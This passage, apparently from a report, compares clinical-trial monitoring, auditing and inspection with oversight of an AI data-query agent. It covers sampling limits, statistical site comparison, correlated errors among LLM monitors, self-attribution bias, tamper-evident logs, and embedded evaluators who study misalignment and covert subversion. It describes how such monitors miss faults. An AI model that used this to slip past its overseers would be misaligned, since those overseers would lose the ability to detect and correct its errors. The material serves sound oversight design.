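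The conclusions about every drug stayed the same. The work took 61,073 person-hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each field that changed.

That is strong evidence against checking everything in a trial like this one, but weaker evidence about other trials. I-SPY COVID was looking for large benefits, so small errors were unlikely to change its conclusions. Sites and monitors chose which patients to check instead of selecting them at random. Some of the 1,234 changes may also have come from concurrent routine data cleaning, in which case verification achieved even less. The people who assessed the sponsor's approach included some who had helped run the trial.

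The daily checklist also mattered to the result. Staff had used it to collect the data systematically, so there was little to correct during verification. The equivalent for an agent would be to restrict what it can enter and send, as the fixed wording for queries does, before deciding how many of its drafts a person should read.

### The accuracy of the checkers

These studies show what happened when monitors checked more or less, but not how many errors the monitors missed. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) looked for that figure in 28 articles, 16 of them with quantitative results, and found no absolute measure of accuracy. Such a measure needs both sensitivity, the share of real errors that a check catches, and specificity, the share of correct entries that it leaves alone. Calculating either requires knowing whether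 each entry is correct, but the reviewed studies had compared one fallible check with another.

ADAMON comes closest to measuring what share of problems monitors catch, though only for consent. Its monitors and auditors both examined the consent process for 1,402 patients, and at least one of the two groups found a problem in 508 cases. The monitors had reported 432 of these, or 85%. The true share would be lower if both groups missed some of the same problems. Consent forms are also fairly easy to check, so monitors may catch a smaller share of problems that are harder to judge.

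Hamidi and colleagues offer an explanation for why light monitoring does as well as heavy monitoring. If the check itself misses many errors, doing less of it makes little difference. If they are right, ADAMON's result reflects the weakness of full checking as much as the strength of sampling, and it doesn't show that a few checks are enough to make data reliable.

Verification can matter when earlier controls are poor. One study in their review, which had few earlier controls on data quality, concluded that errors found through verification would otherwise have affected its results. Hamidi and colleagues argue that nobody should reduce checking without estimating how many critical errors would go undetected. The planted errors used to test a CRO's approvers could also provide such an estimate for its data managers.

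### What a random sample can find

Even a perfect checker can find only what is in the sample. Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of an agent's actions, and a reviewer reads n actions chosen at random. Each action is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the reviewer sees the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the fault occurs | 30 actions read | 300 read | 3,000 read | 30,000 read |
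|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault, a reviewer needs to read about three times as many actions as the average number between faults. A reviewer who reads 300 actions will therefore almost certainly notice a fault that occurs once in 100 actions, but will probably miss one that occurs once in 10,000.

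ADAMON tested light checking on faults so common that almost any sample of files would include one. According to the formula, if 62% of patients have a major problem, a monitor who reads five random files will find at least one 99% of the time.

Rare mistakes matter more for an agent than for a hospital because an agent does much more work. In a trial with 600 patients, a mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably never happen. An agent that drafts 5,000 queries a week would make a 1-in-10,000 mistake about 26 times a year. A data manager who read 300 random drafts every week would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one of these mistakes within a year, but would catch only one or two of the 26 on average.

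A reviewer who overlooks some faults needs a larger sample. If the data manager recognises only half of the faulty drafts, the chance of noticing a 1-in-100 fault in 300 drafts drops from 95% to 78%, and it takes about 600 drafts to get back to 95%. If the data manager cannot recognise the fault at all, reading more drafts does not help.

### Which of an agent's faults light checking would catch

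Light checking works for faults that are frequent and visible in the records. Suppose a model update makes the data-query agent close 2% of its queries before the hospital has given a reason. A sample of 300 queries would almost certainly include at least one of these, and the data manager could see from the record that the reason was missing. The CRO could then correct the agent's instructions for all 40 hospitals at once, which is much easier than retraining the staff at each.

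Faults that are common in only one small group of cases are harder to find. Suppose the agent mishandles 5% of replies in Polish, and these make up 1% of all replies. The fault then occurs in only one in 2,000 replies overall, so a random sample of 300 would reveal it about 14% of the time. A random sample of 60 Polish replies would reveal it 95% of the time. The CRO should therefore sample each language and type of query separately, including the tiny groups.

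Reviewers can't detect some faults from the material they are given. If the sub-agent that translates replies turns "felt odd on the stairs" into "felt fine on the stairs", a data manager who reads only the translation will approve the agent's decision to close the query. Only someone who can read the original reply would find the error. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from the blood pressure reading that the nurse took it too early.

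Random sampling gives too little protection against faults that are both rare and serious, so the CRO still needs automatic rules and approval before the agent acts.

The CRO could also run an experiment like ADAMON to test how much checking the agent's drafts need. It would randomly assign the drafts to two groups. A data manager would read every draft in one group and 20% of those in the other, and correct any mistakes before the drafts took effect. Auditors who did not know which group each draft was in would then count the remaining errors. The CRO could randomize individual drafts instead of whole hospitals, because reading one draft does not change how the agent writes the next, as long as nobody alters the model or its instructions during the experiment.

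To avoid ADAMON's difficulty with the margin, the CRO should first measure the error rate and then set a separate limit for each serious type of error. If 4% of fully checked drafts still contained an error and the CRO would accept up to 6% with light checking, it would need about 1,500 drafts in each group for an 80% chance of showing that light checking stayed within the limit. For an error that occurs in one of every 10,000 drafts, with a limit of two in 10,000, it would need about 157,000 drafts in each group, and auditors would have to read every draft.

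## Detecting problems by comparing sites statistically

If a hospital takes all its blood pressure readings too early, no one can spot the mistake from a single reading. But the hospital's average will probably be higher than other hospitals', and someone with the whole database can see the difference. Central statistical monitoring is a systematic search for such differences.

### From hundreds of tests to one score

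One widely documented version comes from CluePoints, a company that sells monitoring software. Its main assumption is that data from all the centres in a trial should be comparable, apart from chance and natural variation (Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues, 2019, *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*). The software runs as many tests as possible on all the data, and nobody specifies in advance which variables matter.

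Each test compares one hospital with all the others. For blood pressure, the software might compare the average, the variation between patients, and the variation between each patient's visits. Other tests count side effects per patient, missing entries, or visits dated on a weekend.

Hospitals also differ for innocent reasons, such as the age of their patients. A mixed-effects model allows for this by estimating the variation between hospitals separately from the variation between patients. In the version published by Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, the test for one hospital is:

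z = (hospital average − overall average) / √(σ_c² + σ_r² / n)

Here σ_c is the standard deviation between hospitals, σ_r is the standard deviation between patients at the same hospital, and n is the number of patients at the hospital.

Suppose the average systolic pressure in the blood pressure trial is 150, but the 15 patients at one hospital average 139. If σ_r is 15 and hospitals do not naturally differ, z is −2.8 and the P-value is about 0.005, so a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance. If hospitals naturally differ with a standard deviation of 4, z is only −2.0 and the P-value is about 0.05.

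In *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection* (2023), Niangoran, Journot and colleagues simulated trials with ten centres, one of them faulty. An ordinary t-test, which ignores natural variation between centres, caught a 10% shift in the faulty centre's average 69% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged more than half of the sound centres. The mixed-effects test, which allows for this variation, wrongly flagged fewer than 10%, but it caught only 7% of the 10% shifts and 54% of the 30% shifts.

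Because a trial yields hundreds of P-values per hospital, some will be small by luck. The software therefore combines them into a weighted geometric mean, which Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give in simplified form:

G = exp(Σ wⱼ ln pⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the P-value of test j and wⱼ is its weight. Tests that largely repeat one another get smaller weights, so that one oddity does not count several times.

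G is not itself a P-value. At a hospital with nothing unusual, P-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.37. A resampling procedure then estimates how often a value as low as the hospital's G would arise by chance. This gives an overall P-value, P, and the hospital's final score is:

Score = −log₁₀(P)

The software flags hospitals that score 1.3 or more, which corresponds to P ≤ 0.05. A score of 2 corresponds to P = 0.01, and each further point to a P-value ten times smaller. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, note that the score is not adjusted for multiple testing, so the software will flag some sound hospitals. In a trial with 40 sound hospitals, this threshold would produce about two false alarms. The researchers prefer false alarms to missing real problems.

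### The fraud in the ESPS2 stroke trial

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) ran from 1989 to 1995 and tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre enrolled 438 patients, most of whom really had the disease but never received the trial's drugs. Tests later showed that all the blood samples from this centre were mixtures of blood from a few people.

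De Viron, Trotta and colleagues reanalysed the trial's database in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (2021). The analyst did not know where the fraud was, what it consisted of or how large it was. The software ran 838 tests on each centre and flagged five centres.

The fraudulent centre ranked second, with a score of 4.14. It had reported serious adverse events but no minor ones. Its patients took their drugs almost perfectly, and their pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little, both between patients and from visit to visit.

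The top-ranked centre scored 5.0 only because its patients were older and sicker than the rest. The other three scored about 1.5, which is weak evidence of a problem, since chance would flag about three of 60 sound centres. The score is useful only for deciding where to look, and a person still has to find out why the data are unusual.

De Viron and colleagues then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database to find out when the fraud became detectable.

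| Share of the fraudulent centre's data | Date | Patients enrolled there | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
| 25% | May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 30% | September 1991 | 241 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 50% | February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
| 75% | December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |
| 100% | June 1995 | 438 | 4.14 | 2 |

In the real trial, the team's suspicions led to a statistical assessment in June 1992, an audit in January 1993 and confirmation of the fraud in June 1993. Routine scoring could have flagged the centre in May 1991, 13 months before the statistical assessment.

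It's less certain that anyone would have acted on this result. The centre ranked fourth with a score of 1.73, which is not alarming, and the sponsor would have had three higher-ranked centres to investigate. The analysis was also retrospective and used clean data, which may have made the fraud easier to detect. Five of the seven authors listed CluePoints as an affiliation.

### Results from other trials

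Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues tested statistical flags in an ongoing trial (*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, 2015). A senior monitor visited 12 flagged sites and nine others, including low-scoring sites that local teams suspected of having problems. The visits produced findings at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and two of the nine others. The sample is small, but the gap is much wider than the one Stenning and colleagues found with preset warning signs in cancer trials.

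A larger study, published by de Viron and colleagues in 2024, followed 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. After the trial teams investigated, scores fell at 83% of the sites. Some drop would be expected even if nobody did anything, because a site with an extreme score tends to score lower next time (regression to the mean). In two older trials without statistical monitoring, scores fell at 56% of the sites that the software would have flagged. The difference suggests that acting on the flags helped, but the comparison was not randomised, and most of the researchers worked for CluePoints or held its stock.

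A more sceptical academic review, *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), examined 30 reports published up to 2018 and concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough to justify wider adoption. Most of the evaluations lacked full information on which sites actually had problems. Without that information, a sponsor cannot know whether it is safe to skip visits to unflagged sites.

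### When many sites share a fault

All these comparisons assume that most sites are sound and that sites make errors independently. De Viron and colleagues warn that detection can fail when a fault affects more than 20% of the data overall, such as when many hospitals misunderstand the protocol in the same way.

A short calculation explains why the limit is near 20%. Let w be the share of hospitals with the fault, and suppose that all hospitals are the same size and the fault is very large. The faulty hospitals pull the overall average towards themselves and also increase the estimated variation between hospitals. Their distance from the average, in standard deviations, approaches:

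√((1 − w) / w)

A test at P = 0.05 flags a hospital if this distance is more than 1.96. If 8 of the 40 hospitals have the fault, the distance is 2.0 and the test flags them. If nine have it, the distance is 1.86 and the test misses them, however large the error is. The exact limit is 20.65% of hospitals, as Desmet and colleagues found numerically. If all 40 hospitals have the fault, the average moves with them and none stands out.

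Trials often stay below this limit because hospitals differ in staff, equipment and habits. Even in the trial behind *Central statistical monitoring*, only nine of 109 centres (8%) had fabricated data.

### Forty copies of one agent

Suppose the CRO runs 40 copies of its data-query agent, one for each hospital, all with the same model and instructions. If the model doesn't recognise "felt odd on the stairs" as a possible side effect, all 40 copies will wrongly close such queries. The copies' results would differ only because the hospitals' replies do, so none would stand out. A low score would mean a copy behaves like the other 39, which is no evidence that it behaves correctly.

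Statistical comparison can still find local faults. One copy of the agent might have outdated instructions or the wrong permissions, or one hospital might reply in a language that the agent handles badly. In the case Bhandari described, the sites used the same tool for different work, and comparing results by site exposed the fault. The CRO should therefore keep making these comparisons, but it needs another way to find faults that all the copies share.

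### How similar different models' mistakes are

One remedy is to have a different model check the agent, which works well only if the second model makes different mistakes. Several recent studies have measured how much models' mistakes differ.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

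*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough, and forecasting is very different from handling data queries, but it suggests that three models can be much less independent than three people.

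The same problem appears when models judge other models' answers or act as a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

Effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Many questions were ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

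The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using different providers did not help much, because among the leading models tested, those from different providers were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another.

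### What a second model adds

The averages that Hossain and colleagues report can be used to estimate how many of an agent's errors a second model would expose. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 wrong. A second leading model with the same accuracy would repeat about 48 of those errors and expose about 32. If the two models erred independently, the second would expose about 74.

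A smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) may be less accurate but more independent. In the experiment, the small models were right 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of the leading models was 0.07. Such a checker would expose about 44 of the 80 errors, but it would also disagree with about 304 correct decisions, compared with about 32 for the leading model. The data manager would have to read more than five times as many disagreements to catch 12 more errors.

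The best checker would be accurate and make different mistakes from the model it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to look for one. The method measures how well a file-compression program shrinks two models' answers together, after correcting for how often each character appears. Answers that share many patterns compress well together. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had 48% less above-chance shared failure than the most similar pairs. But even the most different pairs still had some shared failure, and the link between similarity and shared failure was modest after controlling for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their answers. The CRO could use this method to shortlist checkers, then test them on real queries.

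The agent's own model is the weakest choice of checker because it has the same blind spots. Models also tend to rate an action as safer and more correct when the conversation presents it as their own earlier work, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The bias was much weaker when the model saw the same action in a fresh conversation. If the CRO has to use the same model, it should at least start a new conversation for each check.

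### Comparing the agent with its own past

Supervisors can also compare the agent with itself over time. If the 40 copies together handle 5,000 queries a week and normally close 70% after the first reply, random variation would keep that figure within about 1.3 percentage points of 70% in 95% of weeks. A rise to 72% would therefore be worth investigating, even though it is well within the acceptable range of 60% to 80%. The cause might be a model update that affected every copy, which a comparison between copies would miss.

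The hospitals' replies may also have changed. To find out whether the replies or the new version of the agent is the cause, the CRO can run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 past replies, without letting either act on them, and read the cases where their decisions differ.

Comparison over time cannot reveal a fault that was there from the beginning. If the agent has always closed queries about patients who felt odd on the stairs, its record will look stable. A new but rare fault can also go unnoticed, since five extra wrongly closed queries a week would change the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. And if the CRO changes the instructions after one extreme week, the next week will probably look better even if the change did nothing, because of regression to the mean.

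### Planted cases with known answers

A test case with a known answer can reveal a fault that all the copies share, because the correct answer comes from outside the fleet. The CRO could feed the labelled replies from its validation tests to the agent in a copy of the trial's data system. If all 40 copies close the query about the stairs, they all fail the test. One set of cases can reveal a fault in the shared model, and the CRO needs only a few more at each hospital to check the local settings.

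The same cases can help the CRO choose monitors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The CRO needs to know how many of the agent's errors each monitor catches, since two monitors with the same overall accuracy may differ greatly on this.

Planted cases test only what their designers think of. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, tested their own monitoring programs on fake patients. The programs caught those whose values were too close to the average, a typical sign of invented data. They missed several others because the data did not fit the programs' assumptions or because a centre had too few fake patients. If the CRO's planted replies all contain obvious words such as "dizzy" or "pain", the agent could pass and still be unable to recognise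 a vaguer remark. People who did not write the agent's instructions should choose the cases, and the CRO should keep adding real mistakes that its reviewers find.

Khullar and colleagues find that a model monitoring its own work is most biased when it judges an action it has just produced. Testing the monitor on fixed examples written by people or by other models can therefore make it look more reliable than it is. The CRO should instead let the agent handle the planted replies itself, then test whether the monitor catches the agent's mistakes, using the same conversation format as in live work.

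## Audit rights, records and inspection

The CRO runs many of the checks described so far, on its own staff and its own agent. It could misjudge the results or keep bad ones from the sponsor. The sponsor and the regulator therefore need a right to examine the original records, and those records must be kept long enough for them to do so.

### Monitoring, audit and inspection

ICH secures this access through the agreements a sponsor signs before a trial begins. Under section 3.6.3(d) of the guideline, hospitals and, where applicable, service providers should allow monitoring, audits and inspections, and give direct access to their facilities and source records, which are originals such as a patient's chart. A summary would be a poor substitute because it leaves out whatever its writer missed or wanted to hide.

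| | Monitoring | Audit | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Monitors from the sponsor or the CRO | People the sponsor appoints who are independent of the trial | The regulator's staff |
| When | Throughout the trial | When the sponsor's plan calls for it | When the regulator chooses, often after the sponsor applies for approval |
| Typical question | Is this hospital running the trial properly? | Do the processes for running the trial work? | Can the regulator rely on the data, and did everyone obey the law? |
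| Who gets the findings | The sponsor | The sponsor | The regulator |

Suppose a monitor in the blood pressure trial finds that two patients signed an outdated consent form. The monitor reports the problem and has the hospital correct it. An auditor would ask how it arose, and might discover that the CRO emails new forms to all 40 hospitals but never checks whether they are using them. An inspector might arrive two years later, pick a patient from the application and check each reported reading against the patient's chart.

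Section 3.11.2 of the ICH guideline requires auditors to be independent of the trial but not of the sponsor, so they can be the sponsor's own employees. The guideline sets no minimum number of audits. The sponsor plans them under its own written procedures, based on factors such as the number of participants, the complexity of the trial and any problems it already knows about.

FDA does not need an agreement to inspect trial records, because section 312.58 of the American drug-testing rules requires a sponsor to let authorised FDA staff, at reasonable times, see, copy and verify any records and reports relating to a trial. A CRO that has taken on some of the sponsor's duties in writing has the same obligation for those duties. But a software supplier that has taken on none is not clearly covered, so FDA normally has to reach the supplier's data through the sponsor.

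### The confidentiality of audit reports

An audit report may be the frankest written account of a trial's problems, but ICH advises regulators not to request these reports routinely, with the stated aim of preserving the independence and value of audits. A regulator may still request a particular report when there is evidence of serious violations, or during legal proceedings.

The argument for this rule is that it keeps audit reports candid. Suppose an auditor finds that monitors at six hospitals signed off on visits that lasted less than an hour. In a confidential report, the auditor can write that the monitors probably never opened the charts and that the sponsor should recheck all six hospitals. If FDA were going to read the report, the sponsor's lawyers would have a reason to soften the wording. The sponsor might also order fewer audits, since ICH lets the sponsor decide how many to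 do. FDA can do without the report because its inspectors can examine the charts and visit records themselves.

But inspectors visit only some of the hospitals in a trial, often long after the auditors. They could use the audit reports to decide which hospitals to visit. The exception for serious violations is rather circular, because the audit report may be the only evidence of the violation. The sponsor has to disclose important quality problems in its final trial report, but it is the first to judge which ones are important.

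The confidentiality rule's effect on candour is hard to measure, because the reports that would show it are confidential. The rule still seems reasonable for drug trials, because the regulator can inspect the source records itself. If it couldn't, confidential audits would leave outsiders to rely on the company's own account.

### The deleted data at Applied Therapeutics

FDA's right to inspect records is of little use if the records are gone. The agency encountered this problem in a trial run by Applied Therapeutics, a New York drug company, and described it in *Warning Letter 24-HFD-45-11-01* (27 November 2024).

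Applied Therapeutics used Q-global, a web system from Pearson, to record some of the tests that measured whether the drug worked. On 25 March 2024 FDA announced that it would inspect one of the hospitals in the trial. Two days later, a vendor working for Applied Therapeutics deleted the electronic data from certain tests for all 47 participants at every hospital. It also deleted the audit trails, the time-stamped records of who had created, changed or deleted each entry.

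Applied Therapeutics told FDA that the vendor had deleted the data without consulting it. The company recovered the data for all but 11 tests from the system's backup, and pointed out that the answers had been saved in PDFs and paper score reports before the deletion. FDA did not state a motive for the deletion in its letter. For an inspector, the damage would have been the same whether the deletion was careless or deliberate.

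The recovered copies were not enough for FDA, which wrote that without the electronic data in Q-global and the audit trails, it could not verify that the trial data were accurate, consistent and complete. A PDF of a test preserves the answers, but an inspector can't tell from it whether somebody changed one before the PDF was made. A backup is therefore much more useful if it includes the history of changes as well as the final values.

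Applied Therapeutics promised to map where each trial's data were stored, keep its own backups of electronic data, maintain audit trails, and stop outside vendors from deleting files in any system. The ban on deletion is probably the most valuable measure because it works even when nobody is watching. FDA still called the response inadequate, partly because the company had not explained its new procedures in enough detail.

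FDA refused to approve the drug. It also held the sponsor, Applied Therapeutics, responsible for data that a vendor had deleted, writing that the company "has ultimate oversight of the clinical investigation". FDA has taken the same position on CROs.

Inspectors also discovered a dosing error. A supplier had mislabelled the strength of the drug, so between March and June 2021 hospitals gave participants 80% of the planned dose. At one hospital this affected at least 19 people. Applied Therapeutics told the hospitals about the error in June 2021, but the trial report it submitted to FDA in December 2023 gave the planned doses instead of the actual ones. FDA found the error without seeing an audit report, which supports the confidentiality rule, but it might have missed the error if it had not inspected that hospital.

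### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI agents largely lack a regulator like those that oversee clinical trials. In the autumn of 2026, however, two AI developers voluntarily began to admit outside evaluators. One was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

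Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It prefers to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company cannot veto METR's findings, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so it published a table of the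 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Such a table shows readers how much is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

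FDA's letter to Applied Therapeutics also has many redactions, including the name of the drug. But FDA's staff knew what the redactions covered and could act on it. METR has seen the evidence at Anthropic but has no regulatory powers, and the committee, which is part of a legislature, has not seen it.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work on more limited terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".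 Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the access that METR's staff received later. In a trial, this would be like judging the CRO by its own quality report without checking any patient charts. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though the review was published without redactions. The November assessment came with better access but far more redactions, probably because evaluators who see more confidential information are more likely to include details the company wants removed.

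### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
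- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

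Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction may encourage employees to talk, much as confidentiality encourages trial auditors to write frankly. The restriction may also keep the public from ever hearing an employee's warning about something that left no written record.

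Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that it gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

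According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had called its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. That right at least makes it harder for anyone to present an inconclusive result as a clean one.

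### Independence, scope and payment

These evaluators are more independent than a sponsor's auditors but have much weaker rights than FDA's inspectors.

| | Sponsor's auditor | FDA inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it happens | The sponsor | FDA | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and Apollo, by agreement |
| Tie to the company | Often an employee, but outside the trial | Government employee | Separate nonprofit | Separate organisation |
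| What they may see | What the sponsor's plan and contracts cover | Any record or report relating to the trial | Much of what an employee can see | An agreed set of models, data and records |
| Who learns the findings | The sponsor | FDA, and the public if FDA publishes them | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions |

The organisations are funded in different ways. METR runs on donations, though AI companies also give it access and tokens. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the organisation has done no paid evaluations. But 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Although these gifts were unrestricted, an evaluator that depends on them could still hesitate to publish something that would upset the donors.

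*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Drug trial sponsors also pay their auditors, but this is easier to accept because government inspectors may check the trial later, and a sponsor cannot replace an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

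Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to check against, whereas a trial auditor can compare what happened with the protocol, GCP and the law. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it.

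Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One claim at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Specific claims give evaluators something definite to test, but a developer that chooses its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. Trial sponsors also write their own protocols, but a regulator and an ethics committee see them before the first patient enrols.

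The lack of standards is less of a problem for the data-query agent, because an auditor can check each closed query against the agent's transfer list, which states what it may and must not do. METR and Apollo are examining developers and their models. Their reports might help the CRO choose a model, but they would not show whether this agent wrongly closed a query in March.

### Records for the data-query agent

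The audit clause carries over easily to AI agents. The sponsor's contract with the CRO should give the sponsor's auditors direct access to the agent's full logs as well as the CRO's summaries. The CRO needs a matching clause with its AI supplier because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, another party may control the logs a supervisor needs. If the supplier keeps part of the agent's trajectory on its own servers for only 30 days, an audit six months later will find that part missing.

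For each query, an auditor would want the hospital's original reply and the translation, the agent's actions in order, and the name of anyone who approved them. The CRO should also record which model version, instructions and permissions were in force. Without that record, the auditor could see that the agent closed the query about the stairs but not whether a recent change to the agent had caused the mistake.

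The sponsor should receive its own copy of these records every day, and neither the agent nor the CRO's staff should be able to delete it. Applied Therapeutics promised similar protections only after its data had been lost. ICH also says the sponsor should not have exclusive control of data entered into the trial's systems, since it could then change them undetected. Having different parties hold separate copies protects against both deletion and undetected changes.

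Jenkins and colleagues suggest cryptographic integrity checks, which make tampering easier to detect. A common method gives every log entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a function that produces a completely different code if its input changes even slightly. If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Anyone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the CRO should send the latest one to the sponsor each evening. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the sponsor's copy. This method cannot detect entries that were false from the start or actions that the system never recorded.

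Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. The nurse's remark about the patient on the stairs is medical information, and copying it into several logs exposes it to more people. Jenkins and colleagues recommend layered audit trails, access based on role, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator may need. The AI supplier, for instance, might see that a tool call failed without seeing the text of the nurse's reply.

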